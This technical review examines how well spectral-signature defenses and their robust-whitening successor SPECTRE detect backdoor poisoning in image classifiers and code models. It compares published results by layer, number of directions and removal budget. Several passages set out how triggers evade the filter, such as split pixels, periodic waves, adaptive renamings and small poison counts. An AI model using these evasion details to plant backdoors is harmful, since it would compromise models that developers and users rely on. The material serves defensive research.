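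An earlier layer may also be suitable for detecting attacks that target every class, since the maps in *FLARE* showed less separation in deep layers for a patch attack of this kind. The layers that separated the groups also varied between attacks, so a defender who chooses one layer in advance may miss an attack that is visible in another. However, the comparison does not include spectral signatures, and a two-dimensional map can show clusters that a single direction would not separate.

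Studies of other detectors do not settle the matter:

- *EntropyScan* (2026) looks for backdoors in models that process both images and text, using how their attention is spread over an image. The first layer gave the highest detection accuracy in 80 of 96 attack runs, and the signal weakened quickly with depth.
- *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) examines small sets of weights that people add to a language model to fine-tune it. Later layers separated poisoned adapters from clean ones better than early layers did.

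Neither detector measures the variance of features within a class, so these results don't show which layer is best for the spectral score. They do suggest that the best layer depends on what the detector measures.

### Thousands of features for a few thousand images

The choice of layer also determines how many features each image has. A convolutional layer produces grids called feature maps, each recording how strongly one filter responds at each position in the image. Flattening the maps turns every value in them into a separate feature. The standard small CIFAR-10 ResNet has three groups of blocks, and flattening gives 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 features in the first, 32 × 16 × 16 = 8,192 in the second and 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 in the third. The last figure matches the number of features Hayase and colleagues used. Each move to an earlier group therefore doubles the number of features, while the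 class still has only about 5,000 images.

With so many features, chance alone can produce a direction with large spread. Suppose clean examples vary equally and independently in every direction, and the poison adds 1.5 times that variance along Δ, the difference between the clean and poisoned means. If one example in eleven is poisoned, the means are about 4.3 standard deviations apart. For a class of 5,500 images, standard results from random matrix theory predict the cosine between the top singular vector v and Δ, where 1 means perfect alignment.

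| Features per image | Largest variance from noise alone (true value 1) | Cosine between v and Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.2 | 0.99 |
| 4,096 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 8,192 | 4.9 | 0.41 |
| 16,384 | 7.4 | about 0 |

The example keeps the poison equally strong in every row to isolate the effect of extra features. This effect should be smaller in practice, because real features are correlated and much of their variation lies in relatively few directions. A defender who moves to an earlier layer still needs a stronger signal there to make up for the noise.

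Averaging each map over its 64 positions, a form of *pooling*, reduces 4,096 features to 64. Whether pooling helps depends on how many positions respond to the trigger. Suppose the activations at these positions vary independently, each with standard deviation s, and the trigger raises some of them by a.

- If the trigger raises all 64 positions, the distance between the means is 8a/s standard deviations both before and after averaging. Nothing is lost, and v becomes easier to estimate.
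- If it raises only one position, the distance is a/s before averaging and a/(8s) afterwards, so averaging removes seven eighths of the signal.

Averaging each feature map should be safest near the end of the network, where each position responds to a large part of the image. A standard ResNet averages the last block's maps before it classifies the image, so a trigger that changes the label must also change those averages. It need not change the averages of earlier blocks, including the second-to-last one. *FLARE* instead keeps one abnormally large or small value from each map, which should preserve a strong response at a single position.

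The same issue arises with text and code. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) applied spectral signatures to code-completion models, averaging the last hidden layer over all tokens (the short pieces of text that the model reads). When a file was too long for the model, the defense split it into chunks and used the highest chunk's score, so that harmless chunks could not dilute a suspicious one. For all but one attack, removing 2% of the training data caught more than half of the poisoned files. For the remaining attack, catching 80% of the poisoned files required removing 60% of the data. The experiments did not isolate the effect of averaging, and there seem to be no published direct comparisons of averaged and flattened features for this defense.

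Combining features from several layers can perform worse than using a single layer. *Defending the Edge* (2025) tested this in federated learning. With features from the layer just before the classifier, its defense reduced attack success to 1.35%. Attack success was 10.63% with features from a middle layer and 92.84% with early, middle and late features joined. The paper attributes the poor result of joining features to the added dimensions. Differences in scale could also contribute, because a layer with large activations can dominate the joined vector. *FLARE* joins features from all hidden layers, but first rescales every map to a common range and reduces it to one value.

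### Choosing a layer without knowing the poison

Jebreel and colleagues select layers using only clean images. For each class, they find the layer in the second half of the network where the images' average similarity to their class centre rises most, and use that layer and the two before it. Across six attacks on two dataset-network pairs, the largest gap between clean and triggered images fell within those three layers in every case but one. For CIFAR-10, Jebreel and colleagues used about 1,000 trusted images, which the defender in the 2018 setting does not have. The suspect training images might work instead if few of them are poisoned, but the researchers did not test this.

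*FLARE* needs no trusted images. It clusters the whole dataset at once, drops some of the last layers and checks how stable the resulting clusters are. It drops those layers because they separate classes such as birds, planes and cars, which can hide the split between clean and poisoned images. The spectral defense already examines each class separately, so there is less reason to drop these layers.

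Hayase and colleagues select the target class using a score that rises when their filter appears to have found the poison. They also use this score to choose the number of dimensions, but not the layer. Using it to choose the layer would be a natural extension, but scores from layers with very different features might not be comparable.

Another way to choose the layer is to plant a backdoor. *CSO-LLM* (2026), a method for checking language models, makes copies of the suspect model and fine-tunes some of them to respond to a known, meaningless trigger. It then selects the layer where that trigger has the clearest effect. If the suspect model already has a backdoor, the copies fine-tuned on the trigger simply have two.

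A defender using spectral signatures could choose a layer by adding a few hundred poisoned images of their own to the training set, training a temporary network, and checking which layer's features give those images the highest outlier scores. The defender would know which images they had planted, so they could measure detection directly, as Tran and colleagues did. The test would require an extra training run, and its result might not carry over if the attacker's trigger were very different. For example, a defender who plants a single-pixel trigger could choose a layer where warped images go undetected, so planting several kinds of trigger would be safer.

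## How many directions should be used, and how many examples removed?

Besides choosing a layer, the defender has to decide how many singular vectors to score with and how many examples to remove. Tran and colleagues used one vector and removed 1.5 times an assumed upper bound on the number of poisoned examples. Researchers who applied the defense to models of source code have varied both numbers, and their results conflict.

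### Guessing the number of poisoned examples

Removing 1.5 times the estimated number of poisoned examples protects against a modest underestimate. If every poisoned example scores higher than every clean one, the filter catches all the poison as long as the estimate is at least two thirds of the true count, which is 334 for 500 poisoned images. A slightly lower estimate may also be enough. About 40 leftover poisoned images did little harm in the single-pixel attacks of Hayase and colleagues, so with a perfect ranking, an estimate of about 307 would be enough against that trigger.

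Overestimating the number of poisoned examples removes more clean data, and it can't correct a bad ranking. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter on correctly labelled poisoned images that do not show the trigger. The filter flagged 135 images in a class with 100 poisoned ones. It found none of the poisoned images for most of the class pairs tested, and almost half in the best case. Choosing 135 images at random would have caught about 15. In most pairs, then, the poisoned images must have been closer to the class mean along v than many of the clean ones, and a moderately larger budget would still have removed mostly clean images.

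That test removed a fixed 15% of the class, so the defender didn't need to estimate the number of poisoned examples but still had to guess at an upper limit. Removing 15% can catch all the poison only if at most 15% of the class is poisoned, and it discards 15% of a class that has no poison. The original rule, which removes the same number of examples from every class, can discard even more clean data. In one set of tests in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022), it removed about 18% of the clean data and caught between 43% and 97.5% of the poison, depending on the attack.

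### Scoring along several directions

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, extended the score from one singular vector to the top k. If v₁, …, v_k are those vectors, r is an example's feature vector and μ is the mean, the score is

s = √( ((r − μ) · v₁)² + … + ((r − μ) · v_k)² ).

With k = 1, this score ranks examples exactly as the 2018 score does. With k equal to the number of features, it is the distance from the mean, and most of the directions that contribute to it are unrelated to the poison. The useful values of k lie in between.

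Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi argue that code needs more directions because a trigger made of code is a more complex change than a coloured pixel, so it may affect the features in many dimensions. The mixture model from the 2018 paper suggests another reason, which applies to any trigger. Suppose clean examples have a variance of 4 along direction A and 1 along direction B, and poisoned examples have the same variances but are centred 10 units away along B.

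| Poisoned share | Variance along A and B | Top direction | Average squared score with k = 1, clean and poisoned | Average squared score with k = 2, clean and poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 and 2 | A | 4 and 4 | 5 and 103 |
| 10% | 4 and 10 | B | 2 and 82 | 6 and 86 |

At 1%, the poison adds too little variance to make B the top direction, so the top vector alone misses it completely, but the second vector reveals it. At 10%, the top vector already points at the poison, and the second mostly adds noise. A defender is therefore likely to need more directions when poison is rare.

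### Backdoors in code

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi trained models to predict a function's name from its body, using two datasets of Java and Python code with roughly 500,000 functions each. Their triggers were dead code, which never runs. A *fixed trigger* is the same snippet every time, such as a print statement that executes only if a random number between 0 and 1 is negative. A *grammatical trigger* is a snippet drawn at random from a set of rules, so it varies between examples. Some attacks labeled every poisoned function with the same name, while others added "new" to the front of the correct name.

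With 10 directions (k = 10) and the usual removal factor of 1.5, the defense worked well on a model that reads code as a sequence of tokens. At 5% poison with a single target name, it caught at least 99.9% of the poisoned functions, and the backdoor never worked after retraining. The defense was less dependable at 1% poison, where it caught 99.8% of the functions poisoned with grammatical triggers in Python but only 3.9% in Java.

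The choice of features mattered at least as much as k. A second model, code2seq, reads paths through a program's syntax tree and averages them into one vector. The filter caught at most 32% of the poison in Java when it used that average. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi then used the model's context vectors, which are the weighted combinations of paths that the model uses to produce each word of a function's name. They gave each function the score of its most extreme vector. At poisoning rates of 5% or more, this caught at least 93% of the poison.

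Raising k, the number of directions, above 1 improved detection sharply in several cases that used context vectors, though not steadily as k increased. The chosen value of 10 was a compromise between detection and computing time, and later researchers adopted it as the standard setting.

Catching most of the poisoned examples did not always remove the backdoor. In one code2seq attack, the filter caught 96.0% of about 26,000 poisoned functions, leaving roughly 1,000 in the training data. After retraining, the model still produced the attacker's chosen name for 31.6% of triggered inputs.

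### Centering when there are no classes

A function name or a one-sentence summary is a sequence of words, so the training data has no classes to examine separately. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi therefore subtract the mean of the whole training set, compute the singular vectors once, and remove the highest-scoring examples overall.

Filtering the whole dataset at once makes the contamination equal to the dataset poison rate. Poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10 fills about 9% of the target class, but poisoning 1% of a code dataset contaminates only 1% of the examples being filtered. Lemma 3.1 then requires the means to be about 24.5 standard deviations apart instead of about 8. The clean variation also includes all the ordinary variety of the dataset. Both effects make it less likely that the top vector points at the poison. However, the filter removes examples once instead of once per class, so with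 a perfect ranking at 5% poison, the clean examples removed would make up only 2.5% of the dataset.

### Does a larger k help?

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, tried k = 1, 2 and 3 at 5% poison, with features from CodeBERT, a pretrained model of code. They also introduced an *adaptive trigger*, which renames the variables in each function to suit that function. The table shows the share of poisoned examples that the filter caught with a budget of 1.5 times the poison count. (Their printed formula divides by the number of removed examples, which would cap the result at 67%, so the published figures must be shares of the poison.)

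| Task and trigger | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, fixed | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Summaries, grammatical | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Summaries, adaptive | 15.4% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Function names, fixed | 86.5% | 97.8% | 96.2% |
| Function names, grammatical | 42.5% | 97.2% | 97.7% |
| Function names, adaptive | 41.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |

No single number of directions (k) was best, even within one paper at one poison rate. For grammatical triggers in function naming, adding a second direction more than doubled the number of poisoned examples caught, as would be expected if the poison's signal lay along the second direction. For adaptive triggers in summarization, adding directions made already poor detection worse.

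Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of settings, in *Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?* They used Python functions paired with one-sentence summaries. Every poisoned function had the same summary, a claim that the function loads safely from disk. Without a defense, all the attacks succeeded on 100% of triggered inputs, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

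They tried seven values of k (1, 2, 3, 10, 15, 20 and 50), features from CodeBERT or a similar model, CodeT5, and removal of 10% or 15% of the data. These 28 settings, applied to three triggers at three poison rates, make 252 combinations. They retrained the model and measured attack success for each combination, then compared the best setting with the usual one, which they define as k = 10 and a removal budget of 1.5 times the poison rate.

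| Trigger | Poison rate | Attack success, usual setting | Attack success, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

Le and colleagues report that the usual setting was suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios, with an average improvement of 41.67 percentage points. Attack success fell in only five of the six, and in one of those it fell by a single point. The sixth appears to be the adaptive trigger at 1%, where both settings reduced attack success to zero and only the quality of the summaries differed.

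These improvements are also larger than a defender could expect. Le and colleagues chose the best of 28 settings after measuring attack success for each, which requires knowing the trigger. The table shows that a better setting existed, but a defender who didn't know the trigger couldn't find it this way.

Their results by k are more useful because they group many settings together. At 1% poison, attack success averaged 10.8% with k of 10 or more and 97.8% with smaller k, a difference in the direction the mixture model predicts. At 5% and 10%, the averages for small and large k differ little and their intervals overlap. The lowest averages at 5% came from k = 3, with 38.6% for CodeT5 features and 57.6% for CodeBERT features. At 10% they came from k = 2, with 71.2% and 73.6%. These experiments therefore give good support to the advice to use many directions against rare poison, but much less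 to the advice to use few against common poison.

The removal budget complicates this pattern. Removing 10% or 15% of the data takes out 10 to 15 times as many examples as were poisoned when the poison rate is 1%, but only 1 to 1.5 times as many when it is 10%. With 10% poison and 10% removal, the filter catches all the poison only if every example it removes is poisoned. Some of the failures at 10% poison may therefore come from removing too few examples, whatever the value of k. On average, attack success was about 24 points lower after removing 15% than after removing 10%.

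Average attack success was about 30 points lower with features from CodeBERT than with features from CodeT5 for fixed and grammatical triggers, but about 26 points higher for adaptive ones. For fixed triggers at 10% poison, the lowest attack success was 42.1% with CodeBERT and 100% with CodeT5. These comparisons need some caution because the paper's averages by feature model come to about 89% overall, while its averages by k and by removal percentage come to about 73% for what should be the same runs. The paper does not explain the gap.

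Le and colleagues also leave unclear how they centered their data. They print the 2018 algorithm, which processes each label separately, but their task has no classes. They probably centered on the mean of the whole dataset, as Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi did. If they had grouped functions with identical summaries instead, all the poisoned functions would have been in one group that was almost entirely poison, where the score can't work.

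### Two opposite rankings of the triggers

Yang and colleagues found adaptive triggers the hardest to remove, while Le and colleagues found them the easiest. Both groups tested summaries of Python functions at 5% poison. After filtering and retraining a CodeBERT model, Yang and colleagues measured attack success rates of 8.3% for fixed triggers, 10.4% for grammatical ones and 96.4% for adaptive ones. With Le and colleagues' usual setting, the corresponding rates were 98.3%, 100% and 0%.

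The choice of k does not explain the reversal. Yang and colleagues caught over 99% of the fixed triggers with k = 1, 2 or 3 while removing 7.5% of the data. Le and colleagues tried the same values of k and removed more data, but even in their best result for the fixed trigger, the attack still succeeded 28.1% of the time. For the adaptive trigger, Le and colleagues' published figures imply that their best setting with 15% removal caught about 94% of the poison, compared with at most 15% for Yang and colleagues. Some other difference in how the two groups built the attack or the filter must explain the reversal.

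*Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) argues that adaptive triggers are detectable because the search that generates them tends to produce similar patterns, which leave a signature. But the paper also presents a rival attack as harder to detect, and it does not test why the earlier results disagree.

Both groups also apply the filter to test inputs and count a triggered input as blocked if the filter flags it. An attack success rate of 0% can therefore mean either that the retrained model has no backdoor or that the backdoor remains but the filter blocks the inputs that would activate it.

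For some triggers, no removal budget is likely to help. In *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted harmless backdoors in code models by marking some training examples, so that owners could prove a stolen model was theirs. Their triggers replace single letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. The spectral filter's detection rate was between 4.4% and 6.6% when they marked 5% of one dataset, and between 15.4% and 16.7% when they marked 15%, about what removing examples at random would have achieved.

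### Judging a setting without retraining

Retraining a model for every setting is slow, so researchers often compare settings by *recall*, the share of poisoned examples that the filter removes. Le and colleagues propose using the share of the remaining data that is clean instead. Across all their runs, this share had a rank correlation (where 1 means the rankings match exactly) of 0.76 with the defense's success, compared with 0.31 for recall.

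If a share p of the data is poisoned, the filter removes a share q of the data and recall is R, then the clean share of what remains is

1 − p(1 − R)/(1 − q).

If 10% of the examples are removed with a recall of 90%, poison makes up about 0.1% of the remaining data when p is 1%, but 1.1% when p is 10%. Recall doesn't reflect this difference, so the clean share of the remaining data can be a better measure when a comparison mixes poison rates.

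For a defender with one dataset, p is fixed, and the clean share largely loses its advantage over recall. At a given removal percentage, the two measures must rank all settings identically. Raising the removal from 10% to 15% at the same recall increases the poison share of the remaining data by only about 6% in relative terms. This makes it hard to see why, in the runs with 5% poison, Le and colleagues report a correlation of 0.57 for the clean share and −0.05 for recall. Calculating either measure also requires knowing which examples are poisoned, so a defender could do it only with poison planted for the purpose, as in the layer test described earlier.

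### Estimating the poison rate

Choosing k by the poison rate also requires an estimate of that rate. Le and colleagues suggest comparing the model's score on test data from the same source with its published score. They measured summary quality by BLEU, which rates word overlap with a reference text from 0 to 100. A clean model scored 17.5, while models attacked with grammatical triggers scored 18.0, 21.5 and 25.6 on test data poisoned at 1%, 5% and 10%.

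The score increases because a backdoored model reproduces the attacker's sentence exactly, so each poisoned test example scores close to 100. Dividing the increase by the 82.5 points between 17.5 and 100 gives estimated poison rates of 0.6%, 4.9% and 9.8%, close to the true rates. But this method works only if the test data contains the same share of poisoned examples as the training data. At a 1% poison rate, the increase is also small enough to be mistaken for ordinary variation between training runs.

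A defender could detect these particular attacks more easily by counting repeated summaries. Every poisoned function has the same summary, so at a 5% poison rate that summary appears on at least one function in twenty. Counting would reveal the poison rate and most of the poisoned examples without any singular vectors. An attacker could avoid this by varying the target text, as Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi did by putting "new" in front of each correct name, but that backdoor was harder to install, working on no more than 70% of triggered inputs at a 10% poison rate.

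## Which triggers does the defense miss, and does whitening help?

A larger budget or more directions can help only if the score tends to rank poisoned examples above clean ones. It often doesn't when the top singular vector v follows the variation among clean examples instead of the poison. Hayase and colleagues blame this for the 2018 defense's failure on most of the attacks they tested. Their defense, SPECTRE, whitens the features before scoring to even out the clean variation.

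### A class in which the poison scores zero

Suppose a class has eight clean examples, two at each of the points (1, 10), (1, −10), (−1, 10) and (−1, −10), and two poisoned examples at (6, 0). The class mean is (1.2, 0). After centering, the squared distances add up to 65.6 along the horizontal axis and 800 along the vertical axis, so v is vertical. The poisoned examples have no vertical offset and score 0, while every clean example scores 100. A filter that removes the three highest-scoring examples therefore removes only clean ones.

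The poisoned examples are still six standard deviations from the clean mean horizontally, measured by the spread of the clean examples. Dividing each coordinate by the clean examples' standard deviation, which is 1 horizontally and 10 vertically, changes the sums of squares to 65.6 horizontally and 8 vertically. The vector v therefore becomes horizontal, and the filter removes both poisoned examples and one clean one.

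| Point | Examples | Score before dividing | Score after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 2 poisoned | 0 | 23.04 |
| (−1, 10) and (−1, −10) | 4 clean | 100 | 4.84 |
| (1, 10) and (1, −10) | 4 clean | 100 | 0.04 |

Without the division, using a second direction would not help, because adding the squared horizontal projections gives the poison a total of 23.04 and every clean example at least 100. More poison at the same point would not help either, because the vertical variance is always larger. At contamination ε, the variance is 100(1 − ε) vertically and (1 − ε)(1 + 36ε) horizontally.

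Dividing by the clean spread is the simplest form of whitening. When features are correlated, the defender also removes the correlations by multiplying each centered feature vector by Σ^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the clean covariance matrix. But the defender doesn't know which examples are clean, so they can't compute the clean covariance directly.

### Split pixels, waves and clean labels

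Hayase and colleagues tested three kinds of attack on the "deer" class of CIFAR-10 that the 2018 experiments did not cover:

- In a *multi-pixel attack*, the attacker divides the poisoned trucks into two or three groups and marks each group with a different pixel. At test time, the attacker puts all the pixels on the same image.
- In a *periodic attack*, the trigger is a sine wave that covers the whole image with stripes repeating every four pixels. A two-wave version splits the poisoned images between horizontal and vertical waves.
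- The clean-label attacks follow Turner and colleagues, with a small black-and-white patch in each corner as the trigger. Two versions use adversarial perturbations, one limiting their overall size (ℓ2) and the other the largest change to any pixel value (ℓ∞). The third blends images with a generative model.

The table shows how many poisoned images the 2018 filter caught when it removed 1.5 times as many images as the attacker had poisoned.

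| Trigger | Of 500 poisoned | Of 250 | Of 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixels | 172 | 9 | 0 |
| Three pixels | 147 | 0 | 0 |
| One wave | 19 | 2 | 0 |
| Two waves | 176 | 10 | 0 |
| Clean-label, ℓ2 | 500 | 250 | 1 |
| Clean-label, ℓ∞ | 500 | 250 | 0 |
| Clean-label, generative | 500 | 47 | 28 |
| Random removal, for comparison | about 70 | about 18 | about 5 |

Splitting the trigger weakens the signature, as the variance formula predicts. If two equal groups of poisoned images move the same distance in perpendicular directions, each direction gains only about half the variance that a single group of the same total size would add. The filter should therefore find 500 images split between two pixels about as hard to catch as 250 images with one pixel. It caught 34% of the split images and 41% of the single-pixel images. The attacker loses little by splitting the trigger, because the pixels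 reinforce each other at test time. With 500 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 83.0% of the time with one of the two pixels and 98.7% with both.

The single wave is a more serious problem for the defense. In the 2018 experiments, the filter missed poisoned images mainly when the network had learned the trigger poorly, which limited the damage. With the single wave, the attack succeeded on 97.5% of triggered images, yet the filter caught only 19 of the 500 poisoned images, fewer than random removal would have. After retraining, the attack still succeeded 97.6% of the time. A network can evidently learn a trigger well without moving the poisoned images' features far along the class's main direction of variation.

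Clean-label attacks were not harder to detect in general. With 250 poisoned images, the filter caught all of them in both adversarial versions, perhaps because the perturbations also made the images unusual. With 125, it caught only one in the ℓ2 version, although that attack succeeded 84.3% of the time. This abrupt change would be expected if v switches from the poison to a direction of clean variation once the poison adds too little variance. An attacker could exploit this by using fewer images. With 62, the ℓ2 attack succeeded 85.6% of the time and the filter caught none of the poisoned images.

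A copying error may explain one apparent exception among the three-pixel results. The filter caught none of the 250 poisoned images, but attack success fell from 90.8% to 36.7% after retraining. The published table gives 36.7% both for one pixel and for all three, whereas the two figures differ in the other three-pixel runs with a working backdoor.

### How SPECTRE works

SPECTRE, short for Spectral Poison Excision Through Robust Estimation, changes only the scoring and the choice of class. For a given class, it works as follows:

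1. Center the features and project them onto the top k singular vectors, which leaves k numbers per example instead of 4,096.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean examples with a robust algorithm, which limits the influence of the poisoned ones.
3. Whiten all the examples with these estimates.
4. Give each example a *quantum entropy score*, explained below.
5. Remove 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned examples, starting with the highest scores.

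The projection in step 1 is necessary because a class has too few images for robust estimation with all 4,096 features. The number of examples required grows like k²/ε², where k is the number of features and ε is the fraction of examples that are poisoned. A CIFAR-10 class with 500 poisoned images has 5,500 images in total, so ε is 9.1%. Ignoring constants and logarithms, robust estimation would then require about two billion examples for 4,096 features and about 300,000 for 50. The theory therefore does not guarantee accurate estimates even after the projection, and the case for SPECTRE on real images rests on experiments.

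The robust algorithm in step 2 assumes that clean features follow a normal distribution. It first pairs up examples and subtracts one from the other to get vectors with a mean of zero. It then computes their covariance and searches for a quadratic function that varies more than it would in normal data with that covariance, which a cluster of poisoned examples can cause. The algorithm drops the vectors where this function has the most extreme values, recomputes the covariance and repeats until it finds no such function. A similar loop estimates the mean. These deletions affect only the estimates, and the defense filters the training data in step 5.

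To define the score in step 4, let h be an example's whitened feature vector, S the covariance matrix of all the whitened examples and ‖S‖ its largest eigenvalue. The score is

hᵀQh / tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1)).

Here I is the identity matrix and tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. The score is a weighted average of the squared projections onto the eigenvectors of S. If the whitening worked, clean data has a variance of about 1 in every direction, so a larger variance suggests poison. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4, which gives the direction of largest variance a weight of e⁴ ≈ 55, compared with 1 for a direction whose variance is 1.

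Setting α to 0 weights all directions equally, so the score is the squared length of h divided by k. As α grows, the score approaches the squared projection onto the top direction alone, which is the 2018 score applied to whitened data. Hayase and colleagues counted the poisoned images that remained after filtering with each choice.

| Attack | Squared length (α = 0) | α = 4 | Top direction only |
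|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 images | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Two pixels, 250 images | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three pixels, 62 images | 22 | 5 | 5 |

Projecting onto the top direction failed against the single-pixel attack because the poisoned images varied widely in many directions, which pulled the top direction 35.7° away from the line between the clean and poisoned means. In the three-pixel attack, the signal was weak and lay mostly along one direction, so ordinary variation in the other directions outweighed it in a score based on length.

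The best k also varies between attacks. It had to be at most 55 for the generative clean-label attack with 500 images, but at least 85 for a two-pixel attack with 31 images. SPECTRE therefore tries a range of values. For each k, it filters the class, computes the covariance of the remaining examples and uses it to whiten the whole class, including the examples it removed. If the filter has removed the poison, this covariance is close to that of clean data, so the poisoned examples stand out clearly after whitening and raise the average quantum entropy score. SPECTRE keeps the k with the highest average and chooses the target class in the same way.

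Across the attacks, this procedure caught 98.2% of the poison on average and 87.1% in the worst case. The best k for each attack, chosen with knowledge of the poison, would have caught 98.6% on average. A fixed k of 20 caught 76.5% on average but none in the worst case.

### Why ordinary whitening is not enough

Whitening with the covariance of the whole class, poison included, would be simpler, but the poison increases the variance along Δ, the difference between the clean and poisoned means, so ordinary whitening shrinks the features most in that direction. In the ten-point class, the variances of the whole class are 6.56 and 80. Dividing the features by the corresponding standard deviations makes both variances 1, so there is no top direction for the defense to find.

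The formula for the class covariance implies that, after ordinary whitening, the clean and poisoned means are at most 1/√(ε(1 − ε)) apart, however far apart they were originally. At 9.1% contamination, this limit is about 3.5. In 50 whitened dimensions, a typical example already lies about √50 ≈ 7 from the mean, so an offset of 3.5 in one direction adds little to that distance.

Wang and colleagues construct a case in which this difference determines whether the filter finds the poison. The clean data varies widely in every direction except one, and all the poison lies along that one. Without whitening, the filter removes only clean examples, so the proportion of poisoned data rises. With ordinary whitening, the top direction is essentially random, while robust whitening finds the poison.

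Hayase and colleagues compared the versions on real features, using the quantum entropy score and an automatically chosen k each time. The table lists how many poisoned images each version caught.

| Attack | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 125 images | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels, 250 images | 0 | 119 | 245 |
| One wave, 500 images | 19 | 421 | 493 |
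| Two waves, 500 images | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| Two waves, 125 images | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Clean-label ℓ2, 125 images | 1 | 125 | 125 |
| Clean-label generative, 250 images | 246 | 239 | 250 |

The single-wave attack is the clearest evidence that the 2018 filter failed because of its score. That score missed almost all of the 500 poisoned images, but their features still differed enough from those of clean images for robust whitening to find 493 of them.

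Ordinary whitening was enough for the clean-label attacks but left many poisoned images in the pixel and wave attacks. Whitening made little difference against the generative attack with 250 images. The 2018 score caught only 47 of them, so most of the improvement there must have come from scoring along several directions.

### Where SPECTRE fell short

After SPECTRE and retraining, the truck-to-deer pixel and wave attacks with at least 125 poisoned images succeeded at most 0.4% of the time. SPECTRE caught none of the poisoned images in any attack that used only 15, but those attacks succeeded no more than 1.8% of the time.

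Hayase and colleagues repeated the three-pixel attack on nine other pairs of classes, which proved harder. With 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE caught fewer than half of them in five pairs. When the attacker labelled deer as "car", it caught none, and the attack still succeeded 34.6% of the time. Even with 500 poisoned images, it caught only 374 of the planes labelled "truck", leaving attack success at 57.6%. The 2018 filter did worse with 500 images, catching fewer than 20 in seven of the nine pairs. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in the worst cases, the chosen layer no longer contained a difference between poisoned and clean images, which whitening can't recover.

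The theoretical guarantee from Wang and colleagues doesn't fully cover SPECTRE as Hayase and colleagues tested it. The proof is for a method that scores whitened examples along the top direction only, and it assumes that the poisoned features vary less than the clean ones, which was not true of the single-pixel attack with 500 images.

The few poisoned examples that a filter misses also add up when training is continuous. Wang and colleagues applied SPECTRE in every round of federated learning. When 15% of the participants were malicious, attack success on CIFAR-10 still reached 75.8%. A few poisoned contributions passed the filter in most rounds, and the model gradually learned the backdoor from them. Wang and colleagues reduced attack success to 1.4% by adding a second model and ending its training on filtered contributions before it could learn the backdoor. This accumulation does not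 occur when a defender filters a fixed dataset once and retrains from scratch.

### A comparison that SPECTRE lost

Two years after SPECTRE, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) obtained very different results in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, which tested several defenses against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. The team, which included Mądry, who co-developed the 2018 defense, wrote its own version of spectral signatures and used the published code for SPECTRE.

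The main measure is accuracy on triggered inputs, the share of triggered test images that the network still classifies correctly, so higher is better. Without a backdoor, it should be close to the clean accuracy of about 86%. A perfect backdoor would lower it to about 10%, because the test includes images from the target class, for which the attacker's label is correct.

| Attack | Poison rate | No defense | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
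|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, first trigger | 1.5% | 19.9% | 31.0% | 20.2% |
| Dirty-label, first trigger | 5% | 12.9% | 13.6% | no result |
| Dirty-label, second trigger | 1.5% | 49.6% | 78.2% | 45.3% |
| Dirty-label, second trigger | 5% | 10.7% | 13.3% | no result |
| Clean-label, adversarial | 1.5% | 75.6% | 85.4% | 80.7% |
| Clean-label, adversarial | 5% | 41.9% | 85.6% | 51.2% |
| Clean-label, trigger only | 5% | 71.7% | 82.7% | 77.0% |
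| Clean-label, trigger only | 10% | 52.1% | 71.9% | 52.3% |

Spectral signatures removed the adversarial clean-label backdoors almost completely but helped substantially against only one of the four dirty-label attacks. SPECTRE did worse than spectral signatures on all six attacks with results for both. By contrast, the defense of Jin and colleagues restored accuracy on triggered inputs to at least 85% in those six attacks. The method of Khaddaj and colleagues restored it to at least 83% in all eight, but required training 100,000 small networks to estimate how training examples affect predictions.

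It is unclear what share of the target class the attackers poisoned. Khaddaj and colleagues define the poison rate as a share of the whole training set. By that definition, poisoned images would make up one-third of the target class in the 5% dirty-label attacks, but the 10% clean-label attack would put the trigger on all 5,000 images in its target class. A network that never saw this class without the trigger should misclassify many of its clean test images, yet overall clean accuracy stayed at 87%. The clean-label rates are therefore more likely to be shares of the target class, and the dirty-label rates may be too.

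If so, the 5% adversarial attack used 250 images, and the success of spectral signatures against it agrees with Hayase and colleagues' finding that the defense caught all 250 poisoned images. SPECTRE's results conflict, because it caught every poisoned image in this kind of attack in 2021 but reduced attack success only from 58.6% to 46.8% in 2023.

SPECTRE choosing the wrong class could explain this, because it filters only one class and would then leave all the poison in place. The networks retrained after SPECTRE had nearly the same clean accuracy as the undefended ones and often similar accuracy on triggered inputs, which fits this explanation. But SPECTRE could also produce these results by choosing the right class and then scoring its examples poorly.

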